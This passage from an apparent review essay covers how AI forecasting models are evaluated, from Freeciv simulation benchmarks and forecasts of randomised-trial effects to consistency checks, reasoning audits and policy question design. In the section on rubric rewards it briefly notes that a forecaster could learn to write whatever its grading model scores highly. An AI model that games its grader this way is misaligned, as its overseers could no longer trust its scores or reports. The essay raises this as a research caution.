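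The nine models that took every section of the test did poorly. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their numerical scores from 0.283 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average Brier score across the nine was 0.205 at turn 90, but at turns 210 and 270 it was 0.287 and 0.264, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Misreading the report does not explain these results, because every model scored below 0.032 on questions whose answers were printed in it.

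Ten people who tried 24 of the numerical questions also found them hard. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, so there is no useful human standard yet.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from sudden breaks in trends. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study on the same kind of world, describes models that do well by extending trends and fail when they are too sure the trends will hold. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that, by turns 240 to 270, about half of the civilisations' treasuries had fallen below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

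To test causal questions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the copy play on. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same quantities with and without being told of the change, and the researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. Knowing about the change improved all nine models' forecasts, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

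A control with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. A condition that changed nothing had little effect on its Brier score (0.165 against 0.169), while the real switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. Lee and colleagues infer that the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is a very poor score, and they do not explain why this model got so much worse when the other nine improved. They describe the interventions as a demonstration, not a full test.

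The gains also don't measure whether a model got the effect right. A model that is told about 500 extra gold and raises its forecast of the treasury will usually improve, even if it is wrong about what the civilisation will do with the money. Scoring the effect itself also requires the unaltered continuation.

### The size of an effect

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, made that comparison in 475 Freeciv worlds. They used eleven kinds of change, including changes to treasuries, diplomatic attitudes and the frequency of disasters. From each saved turn they ran the altered game, the unaltered game and a placebo with a negligible change. Their score for the size of effects, which they call capture, is

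1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|.

A perfect forecaster has a capture of 1, and one who always predicts no effect has a capture of 0. If a change gains a civilisation two cities and the model predicted five, its capture is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, even though it predicted the direction correctly.

The table gives results for four of the eleven models in the main setting. The first column shows the improvement over extending past trends, and a score of zero in the second column is equivalent to guessing. The expert system is GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual on how the game works.

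| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts of quantities | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| Expert system | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than guessing, but all eleven scored below zero on size, meaning that their errors were larger than if they had predicted no effect for every intervention. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real changes. When they had the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the actual effect. Others were much too small, so shrinking every prediction by the same factor would not correct the errors.

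GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at ordinary forecasts but unimpressive at predicting effects. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can forecast events well without being good at predicting what an action would change, though it comes from a game. The expert system's result suggests that this weakness can be corrected. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone and 0.13 with the manual and the tools, so much of what it lacked was knowledge of how the game world works.

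Li, Yu and colleagues also let four models advise an agent that was playing the game, in 36 worlds, and compared the advised plans with plans the agent revised on its own. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the civilisation's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, while Kimi K3's lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. In one game the agent had treated a conditional probability of losing a city as a certainty. Opus pointed this out and had the agent spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

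Freeciv is a doubtful model of politics. Its civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Li, Yu and colleagues found that in the standard game, several of the leaders' personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended. They had to rewrite parts of the program before the civilisations could agree to a ceasefire.

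The rankings agree to some extent with those from real questions. Across 30 models, the yes/no scores in Lee and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.17 for forecasts 150 turns ahead. Li, Yu and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with real-world leaderboards, but each is based on four to six models. When they pooled the leaderboards, the correlation was 0.73, slightly below their benchmark's correlation of 0.76 with an index of general capability. The agreement may therefore mean only that stronger models are better at most things. No real-world leaderboard exists for forecasts of effects, so these comparisons don't test them.

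Simulation is attractive for training because it can produce many outcomes. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying a game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. A computer can generate the hundreds of outcomes needed to detect a ten-point error from a single saved turn. Neither team has trained a model this way, and such a model might learn little beyond the rules of Freeciv.

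### Experiments on real people

A randomised experiment gives the same kind of answer about real people. A lottery decides, for example, who gets job training or reads a campaign message, so the difference between the groups' average results is a causal effect. If a model has to predict that difference before the researchers publish it, its forecast is scored against a causal effect.

In an early attempt, *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the findings of one large study on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

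Wider tests gave more mixed results. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the right result for about 78% of roughly 300 published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside Western countries. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are differences in how strongly a treatment affects different groups, such as men and women, and officials need to know about them to target a programme. The results of both sets of experiments were already public, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them.

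In the best-known study, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the designs of 70 American survey experiments involving more than 119,000 people, along with profiles of invented participants. The model simulated these participants' answers, and the resulting effects were mostly in the right direction. But they were about twice as large as the real ones, as taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports, and the forecasts were much less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments. People who forecast experiments also tend to overestimate effects.

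Forecasting twice the true effect gives the same squared error as forecasting no effect. If the true effect is 3 points, forecasts of 6 and 0 both have a squared error of 9. A model could therefore rank a hundred interventions perfectly and still predict their sizes no better than a forecast of no effect. If the model doubles every effect, users can correct this by halving its forecasts. That may work for survey experiments, where the exaggeration seems fairly regular, but it did not work in Freeciv.

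### Trials that finished after the cutoff

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on results they were unlikely to have seen. Economists often register a trial's design publicly before they have the data. Vivalt collected registrations whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs. One AI model wrote questions from the registrations alone, and another reviewed them. The forecasting models received the registered plans and the questions but had no web access. Of 14,103 draft questions, 1,459 from 36 papers were kept. The rest were dropped, mainly because they had no clearly matching result in the finished paper. One question was how a change in an online shop's pricing would affect the chance that a visitor buys something.

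Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations to make trials with different units comparable. On a test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 is five points. The table covers the 21 papers published from May 2026 onwards. The second column shows the error that remains after removing the part due to chance in the trials themselves, for the 19 papers where that was possible.

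| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without the trials' sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was thus a little over half that of someone who always predicts no effect, or just under 40% after the correction. This shows real skill, and unlike the Freeciv scores, it takes the size of effects into account. Vivalt's summary that the forecasts are generally very accurate is too strong. The effects had a typical size of 0.20 standard deviations (the square root of 0.040), and Astra's errors had a typical size of 0.15. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 of the measured effect, but a few papers with large errors account for much of the total error.

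The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so an official could use the width of the ranges to decide which programmes most need a trial.

Leakage is less of a worry here than in most backtests. Vivalt searched for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports that might have given results away, and excluded the whole paper if any turned up. The models also had to report whether they recalled a result. They reported recall for some of the excluded papers but for none in the final set, which suggests that asking detects recall at least some of the time. Because a model can use a memory without reporting it, Vivalt also ran a stronger check, removing the papers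 that each model had forecast best, up to half of the set. The models still beat the average effect in the remaining papers.

The study has no human comparison on the same questions. Its results are also too noisy to rank the newest models. Running Claude Fable 5 a second time on identical prompts changed its error on the larger set from 0.032 to 0.030. That change is larger than the gap between it and any of the three models closest to it.

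A measured effect gives more feedback for training than a yes or no. If Astra's squared error of 0.021 is used as the variance, the earlier formula implies that detecting an error of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 34 independent results. This can only be compared roughly with the 336 yes/no outcomes, because the scales differ. But trials are scarce. Vivalt's search found 39 usable papers for most of a year, while OpenForecaster had more than 52,000 training questions. The dozens of results within one paper are also not independent, because they share the same participants and often the same treatment.

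### Imitating people and predicting effects

One way around the shortage is to train on each participant's answers instead of on the final effects. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Training on them made a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions for entirely new studies match the distribution of people's answers 36% better.

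However, matching people's answers is different from predicting effects. If a simulation puts everyone's support for a carbon tax 20 points too high, both with and without the campaign message, it still gets the message's effect exactly right. If it puts support 2 points too high with the message and 2 points too low without it, it estimates a true effect of 4 points as 8 points. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones.

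Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared how well models predict individual answers with how well they estimate treatment effects. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models simulated each person's beliefs, support for policies and willingness to act. Their errors on individual answers averaged 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as for two simple statistical models (23 to 24 points). The language models' estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the statistical models.

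Li and Ji picked a prompt that gave the models examples from similar respondents because it produced the most accurate individual answers, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory of environmental behaviour did little to improve the accuracy of individual answers but reduced the error on effects in eight of nine comparisons.

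The models were worst at predicting people's actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate action was 0.11 in the real data but 0.39 in the simulated data, so the models greatly overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action showed no clear pattern.

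The three models were cheap ones from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than those in Vivalt's study, and the statistical models had the advantage of being fitted to the survey. Neither fact much affects the finding that a model's realism is a poor guide to how well it predicts effects, since that finding compares the same models with themselves. So a trainer who rewards a model for imitating people can't assume that its forecasts of policy effects also improve, and has to test them separately.

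### From trials to new policies

New issues are a weak point even for stronger models. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), simulated Americans based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed the real answers to nearly 300 questions by an average of 12 points. Donald Trump's approval was 46% in the simulation and 34% among real people. Only 3% of simulated Americans had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of real people. These are errors in levels, which can cancel out when one level is subtracted from another to estimate an effect. But a model that is this wrong about how much people have heard about data centres gives little basis for predicting how they would react to a ban.

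The trials that models forecast well may also be easier to predict. Vivalt chose registrations with detailed plans, and within that group the models tended to do better on longer ones. Vivalt sees this as a reason for researchers to write fuller plans. The pattern could equally mean that economists write the fullest plans for interventions they already understand.

An accurate forecast of a trial's result can be a poor forecast of what the policy would do nationally. Suppose a training course raises the employment rate of 500 randomly chosen jobseekers by five percentage points. If they got jobs that would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial, a national programme would raise employment by much less, or not at all. Rewarding a model for matching trial results would train it to predict the five-point rise.

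Many decisions are never tested in a randomized trial. The US Treasury, for example, could not have licensed Russian oil sales only in randomly chosen countries. Economists study such policies by comparing places or periods with and without them, and their answers are less certain because something other than chance decided who got the policy. Two of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected study policies this way, one on banning phones in schools and the other on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Two papers are too few to show whether the models' skill at forecasting trials extends to policies that a government introduced without one.

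## Audits of reasoning: whether accurate forecasters understand events

When no trial is possible, an official has to judge a forecast partly by its reasoning. A track record shows how close a forecaster's probabilities have been to what happened, but someone deciding whether to license Russian oil sales also wants to know what the forecast rests on and what would overturn it. "Understanding" is too vague to test directly, so researchers test for abilities that a forecaster who understood an event would have, and that a good Brier score does not guarantee. She could give the reasons that actually drive her forecast and say what evidence would change it. Her forecasts of related events would be consistent with one another, and she would stay accurate when an old pattern broke.

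### Whether the stated reasons drive the forecast

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests whether the written reasoning of EF-8B, a forecasting model, describes what drives its forecasts. EF-8B reads news articles and writes out its reasoning before it gives a probability. For each of 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, then compared how far the forecast moved with how much the reasoning changed. If the reasoning described what drove the forecast, the two would change together. Their rank correlation over 1,303 comparisons was only 0.215, so EF-8B's explanations are a poor guide to which articles mattered, although some of the weakness is probably noise, because most single articles should make little difference and the researchers averaged only three answers per prompt.

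*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) presents EvolveCast, a benchmark that gives a model news from after its training cutoff and compares the change in its forecast with the change in the human crowd's. The models often failed to account for the news and sometimes changed their forecasts in the wrong direction. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the crowd is an imperfect standard, since a model that rightly ignored a misleading headline would score worse if the crowd had been misled by it.

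Updating by Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares two ways for a model to revise a forecast. The model can estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were coming and if it weren't, then combine these estimates by Bayes' theorem, or it can state a new probability directly. Stating the probability directly was more accurate. The error may come from the model's estimates rather than from Bayes' theorem, which gives accurate probabilities only when its inputs are accurate.

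### Grading sources and events as well as outcomes

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is a backtest of 345 resolved questions that grades an AI agent's reasoning separately from its answer. The agent gets a question, a forecast date halfway between the question's opening and resolution, and a news archive that stops at that date. It returns a probability, its sources and, in some versions, a graph with arrows showing which events caused which. Another AI agent, which can read later news, then reconstructs how the outcome came about.

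Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in this reconstruction. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events that also appear in the forecaster's graph. Events match if their wording is similar and their dates are no more than seven days apart. The table covers 525 forecasts by six models on a subset of 120 questions, excluding forecasts on questions that began before the model's knowledge cutoff.

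| Version | Correct | Source precision, right / wrong answers | Key-event recall, right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | 57% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Search, no graph | 69% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and graph | 64% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |

With both search and graph, the agents that got the answer right had clearly better sources. But their recall was only 10.8%, or about half an event out of five on average, so at least 46% of the correct forecasts must have named none of the five.

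The low recall is measured against a harsh standard. The reconstruction can include events from after the forecast date, which no forecaster could have read about. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 reconstructed events they checked and found factual errors in 23%, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim. The difference between right and wrong answers is therefore more informative than the low recall.

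Other researchers looked for errors in the reasoning process itself. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which covers research agents rather than forecasters, reports process errors in 36.9% of the runs that reached a correct answer. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions. They found unsupported jumps in probability, overstated evidence and other flaws, yet the flawed attempts picked the right outcome about as often as the clean ones. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal process errors. Thirty questions are too few to support that conclusion, and a count of correct picks does not show whether the flawed attempts gave less accurate probabilities.

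### What experts found in failed forecasts

FutureSearch studied the reverse case, forecasts that turned out badly. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues used 1,417 of the questions Bosse and colleagues had generated in autumn 2025 and stored about 10,100 web pages for each. This let agents research the same question repeatedly without seeing later news. The best general-purpose agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and FutureSearch's own system scored 0.119 on nearly the same questions.

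Expert forecasters then read 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those that fell furthest behind FutureSearch's system. Comparing the two systems reduces hindsight bias, because the better forecast shows what someone could have concluded at the time. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 forecasts. The other 106 (82%) also scored poorly, but the experts did not seriously fault their reasoning.

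One error concerned a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse, which the lower house had repeatedly scheduled for a vote in 2025 but had not yet voted on. The Opus agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. FutureSearch's system treated the summit as a strong reason for the government to want the bill passed and gave it a 70% chance. The house approved it twelve days before the summit opened. On a second run, the Opus agent found the summit but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

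Nigeria's university lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. The agent put the chance of another strike of at least a week at 72%. At the same press conference, the president had also said the union would meet before deciding, which the agent noted during its research but left out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 30%, partly because talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement.

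The agent misjudged what political leaders wanted in both Brazil and Nigeria. In Brazil it relied on a base rate after the process that produced it had changed, and in Nigeria it mistook a bargaining position for a commitment.

FutureSearch's system also seems more likely to consider how its forecast might go wrong. This was among the three most prominent elements in 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of the Opus agent's. This evidence is weaker because a single call to Gemini ranked the elements, and because FutureSearch's system writes its explanations in a set structure that may include such a passage by default.

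The experts read only forecasts that had gone wrong or lagged behind. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. Those forecasts matter most for training because an outcome reward reinforces them.

### Consistency between forecasts

Researchers can test whether forecasts are consistent without waiting for an outcome, even for events decades away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use a program to write logically related questions, put each one to the forecaster separately, and check the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance that both happen.

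As in the tests on OpenForecaster, one measure of a violation is a trader's profit. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of f and its opposite a probability of g, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)),

which is zero if f and g add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also miss 100% by ten points but give 0.057, because an error of that size matters more near the ends of the scale.

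OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed this check on 58% of the pairs taken from forecasting sites. Among the models tested, larger violations correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions written from news. Violations of the rule about A and B correlated most strongly (0.92 and 0.71). For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. These figures come from a small group of models, and stronger models may be better at both forecasting and giving consistent answers.

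When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to satisfy one consistency rule, violations of that rule fell, but neither its accuracy nor its performance on other rules reliably improved. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposites. It fails the rule about A and B, which requires an answer of 25% (half of 50%). But a forecaster with coherent but false beliefs about the world would pass all ten, so consistency gains like OpenForecaster's are weak evidence of better judgment.

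Newer models do well when the logical link between outcomes is obvious, but less well when asked about related events separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency from most models on the outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin finishing above $200,000 and above $220,000. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on recent ForecastBench questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the average squared violation was 0.047, which implies that the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points.

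Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts. It takes the probabilities, evidence and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and produces a new forecast for each question. Training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this model with simpler methods, and negative numbers indicate improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for opposites and exhaustive alternatives |
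|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to fit the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The reasoning must therefore contain information that GPT-5.1 did not fully use in its probabilities. But it also includes GPT-5.1's findings from separate searches for each related question, so the trained model may have gained from pooling facts rather than following an argument. Averaging ten ordinary forecasts, with no attention to logic, achieved about 70% of the improvement.

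### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the outcome

Scoring a forecast by a single outcome can reward luck, as Xu and colleagues point out, so a trainer might prefer to reward good reasoning. Chai and colleagues rewarded reasoning instead of outcomes when they trained DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its training never used the answer to a question.

DeepForecaster researches for a while, then writes a summary of its current probabilities, its evidence and the questions still open. It discards the raw search results and continues from the summary. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch of work on 15 criteria, three for each of five topics: the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. Each criterion is worth up to two points, and the reward is the share of the 30 possible points, so a stretch with 24 points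 receives 0.8. A stretch with a fabricated fact or another serious violation receives a reward of −1.

Chai and colleagues first taught the model this routine by imitation, then trained it with the rubric on 680 questions. They used GRPO in one version and PPO, an algorithm that compares rewards with a learned estimate, in another. The tests used 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. Most of the Polymarket questions were due to resolve the next day.

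| Forecaster | ForecastBench Brier score | Polymarket Brier score | Correct on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| Market price | – | 0.134 | 81.8% |

Training improved the model's probabilities but did not make it pick the correct outcome more often. All 26 of the PPO version's Polymarket forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct. The gain on ForecastBench is larger than on Polymarket and was measured on more questions, so it is less likely to be due to chance, although this evidence would be weaker if the questions were related.

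The rubric worked better in some setups than in others. When the model kept all its search results and received one grade for the whole attempt, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score (0.198 to 0.197) and made the Polymarket forecasts worse. GRPO improved both.

Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stretch gives a less noisy signal than waiting for the outcome and pushes training in the same direction on average. The proof assumes that each grade equals the amount by which the stretch improved the expected final score, which nobody has shown for GLM-5.2's grades. GLM-5.2 is a reward model like those described in the opening section, so a forecaster could learn to write whatever GLM-5.2 grades highly, and checking for this requires outcomes. Chai and colleagues did not train a version on outcomes, either alone or combined with the rubric, so their experiment doesn't show which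 reward is better or whether the two would complement each other.

### The dispute over accuracy and understanding

*Martingale Score* (2025), a study of how models revise their beliefs, argues for trusting accuracy because a forecaster can do well on a whole set of questions only by looking for evidence and changing her mind in proportion to it. A shortcut might work for one kind of question, but it is hard to think of one that would work for Nigerian strikes, Brazilian bills and interest rates. Using new questions also prevents the forecaster from relying on remembered answers.

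The opposing view is that base rates, a bias towards the status quo and fast reading can produce the same scores without an understanding of events. Liptay and colleagues' breakdown of the Brier scores implies that a forecaster who gave every question the overall share of "yes" answers as its probability would have scored about 0.20. The Opus agent scored 0.131, which is far better, so base rates alone don't explain its accuracy. But when Opus was given ready-made research instead of being allowed to search, its score worsened to 0.153. Doing its own research therefore improved its score by 0.022, twice the gap between the agent and FutureSearch's best system. In WorldReasoner, search raised accuracy by ten points over the models' unaided answers, but adding a graph of causes to search lowered it by four.

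De Neufville, a practising forecaster, has moved towards this view. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), he writes that he now considers subjective, hard-to-quantify judgment less important to forecasting than he used to. He argues that people often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed research. For one question, for example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that others would make.

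His argument is persuasive about accuracy, but the forecaster still needs understanding earlier, when deciding what to look up. The Opus agent could have read about COP30 in seconds if it had thought to search for it.

Average scores also hide failures on unusual questions. Suppose an old pattern no longer holds for one question in 50, and a forecaster relying on base rates says 10% where the evidence supports 70%. This worsens her expected score by 0.36 on each such question, but her average over the whole set by only 0.007. Liptay and colleagues could detect a difference that small with 1,417 questions, but 100 questions would be too few. The people relying on her forecasts would notice the errors most, because the unusual questions are probably the ones they needed help with.

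### Forecasts of AI progress

Old patterns keep breaking in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. The live tests provide two more examples. A bot unexpectedly won the summer Metaculus Cup, and parity on ForecastBench was announced ten months before the benchmark's trend line had predicted.

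Some experts see no special problem in these misses. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and because AI capabilities advance together, the misses may be one large correlated error that need not continue. These experts are partly right, because strongly correlated misses provide little more information than a single miss. Lists of failed forecasts are also selective, since few people collect the AI predictions that came true on time or late.

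This defence works better for forecasts made at the same time than for a run of years. After each year, a forecaster knows how much she underestimated progress and can correct for it, so her next error should be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that a fair median estimate comes out too low four years running is 1 in 16. Such a run is only modest evidence of a flaw, because about one field in 16 would have one by luck, and people pay attention to AI partly because it has surprised them. But if the misses did recur every year, slow updating explains them better than a single piece of bad luck.

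Astral Codex Ten also reports another explanation, that good forecasters' usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea. One such idea is scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. Forecasters who reason from big ideas are usually less accurate, as they were in Tetlock's early research. If AI is an exception, a good record on elections and court cases is a poor guide to who will be right about AI, and a model trained on such questions may learn the wrong method for forecasting AI.

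Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to assume rapid AI progress raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what follows from the assumption. They gave no figures. Not all of these estimates should rise, because much faster progress would make a model more likely to solve a given mathematical problem this year but make today's best model less likely to still be the best next year.

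## Use in policy: which questions get asked and whether forecasts change decisions

An official can use a forecast only if it answers a question that matters to her. The questions that resolve most cleanly often don't matter to her. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) discusses this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A forecast may be highly accurate but too narrow or technical to guide an important decision.

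### Five questions about an alliance

A foreign minister might ask whether her country's alliance with a larger power is weakening. Nobody can score an answer, because "weakening" has no agreed measure and the question has no deadline. A question writer might instead offer her these five questions, which all resolve by the end of 2027.

| Resolvable question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|
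| Will the ally's published figures show fewer than 10,000 troops in the country? | Whether the remaining troops would fight |
| Will the two armies hold their annual joint exercise? | Whether it was more than a routine |
| Will the ally's parliament cut military aid below this year's level? | Whether it was cutting everything else too |
| Will the ally vote against the country on at least three UN resolutions? | What the two governments disagree about in private |
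| Will fewer than half of the ally's voters tell a named pollster that they would defend the country? | What the ally's leaders would do |

All five answers are useful, but they could all be reassuring even if the ally's leader has privately decided not to fight. The minister most wants to know whether the ally would send troops if her country were attacked. A question writer can word that precisely, but like other conditional questions, it resolves only if the attack happens.

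The list also omits whether a weaker alliance would be bad, which two ministers could disagree about even if they agreed on all five probabilities. If the ally is drifting towards a war of its own, looser ties might keep her country out of it.

The trade-off is milder in everyday administration. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments, asked British departments for questions they cared about. It suggested asking when an essential IT upgrade would work, how many people would sign up to a flagship scheme, and how many staff an overstretched team would lose in six months. These questions resolve fairly cleanly, and a manager who learns that the upgrade will probably be late can keep the old system running.

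### Choosing questions that would change a mind

While most forecasting research has tried to improve the answers, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve the questions with a method it calls conditional trees. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100.

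Twenty-one experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters each gave an interview of about an hour. They first gave their probability of extinction. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change that probability considerably. For each event, they said what the new probability would be. A team of question writers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the most promising questions went into a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered parts of that survey.

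The survey measured each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her probability for the main event. If U is the main event and c is a "yes" to the question, the value is

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far p is from q. Dividing this by the value of learning the outcome of U itself gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to resolve.

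Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the alliance will end within ten years. She thinks a troop cut has a 20% chance of happening. A cut would raise her estimate to 30%, and no cut would lower it to 5%, so learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty by about 14% on average. If the ally's president renounced the treaty next year, her estimate would jump to 80%, but she gives that only a 1% chance, so a question about it would reduce her uncertainty by only about 4% on average. The question about the troop cut is therefore the better one to ask, although a renunciation would be far more alarming.

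The table shows superforecasters' average results for some of the interview questions and for some of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections or travel, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
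| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| AI makes purchases autonomously, by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| AI wins a well-known bet on the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

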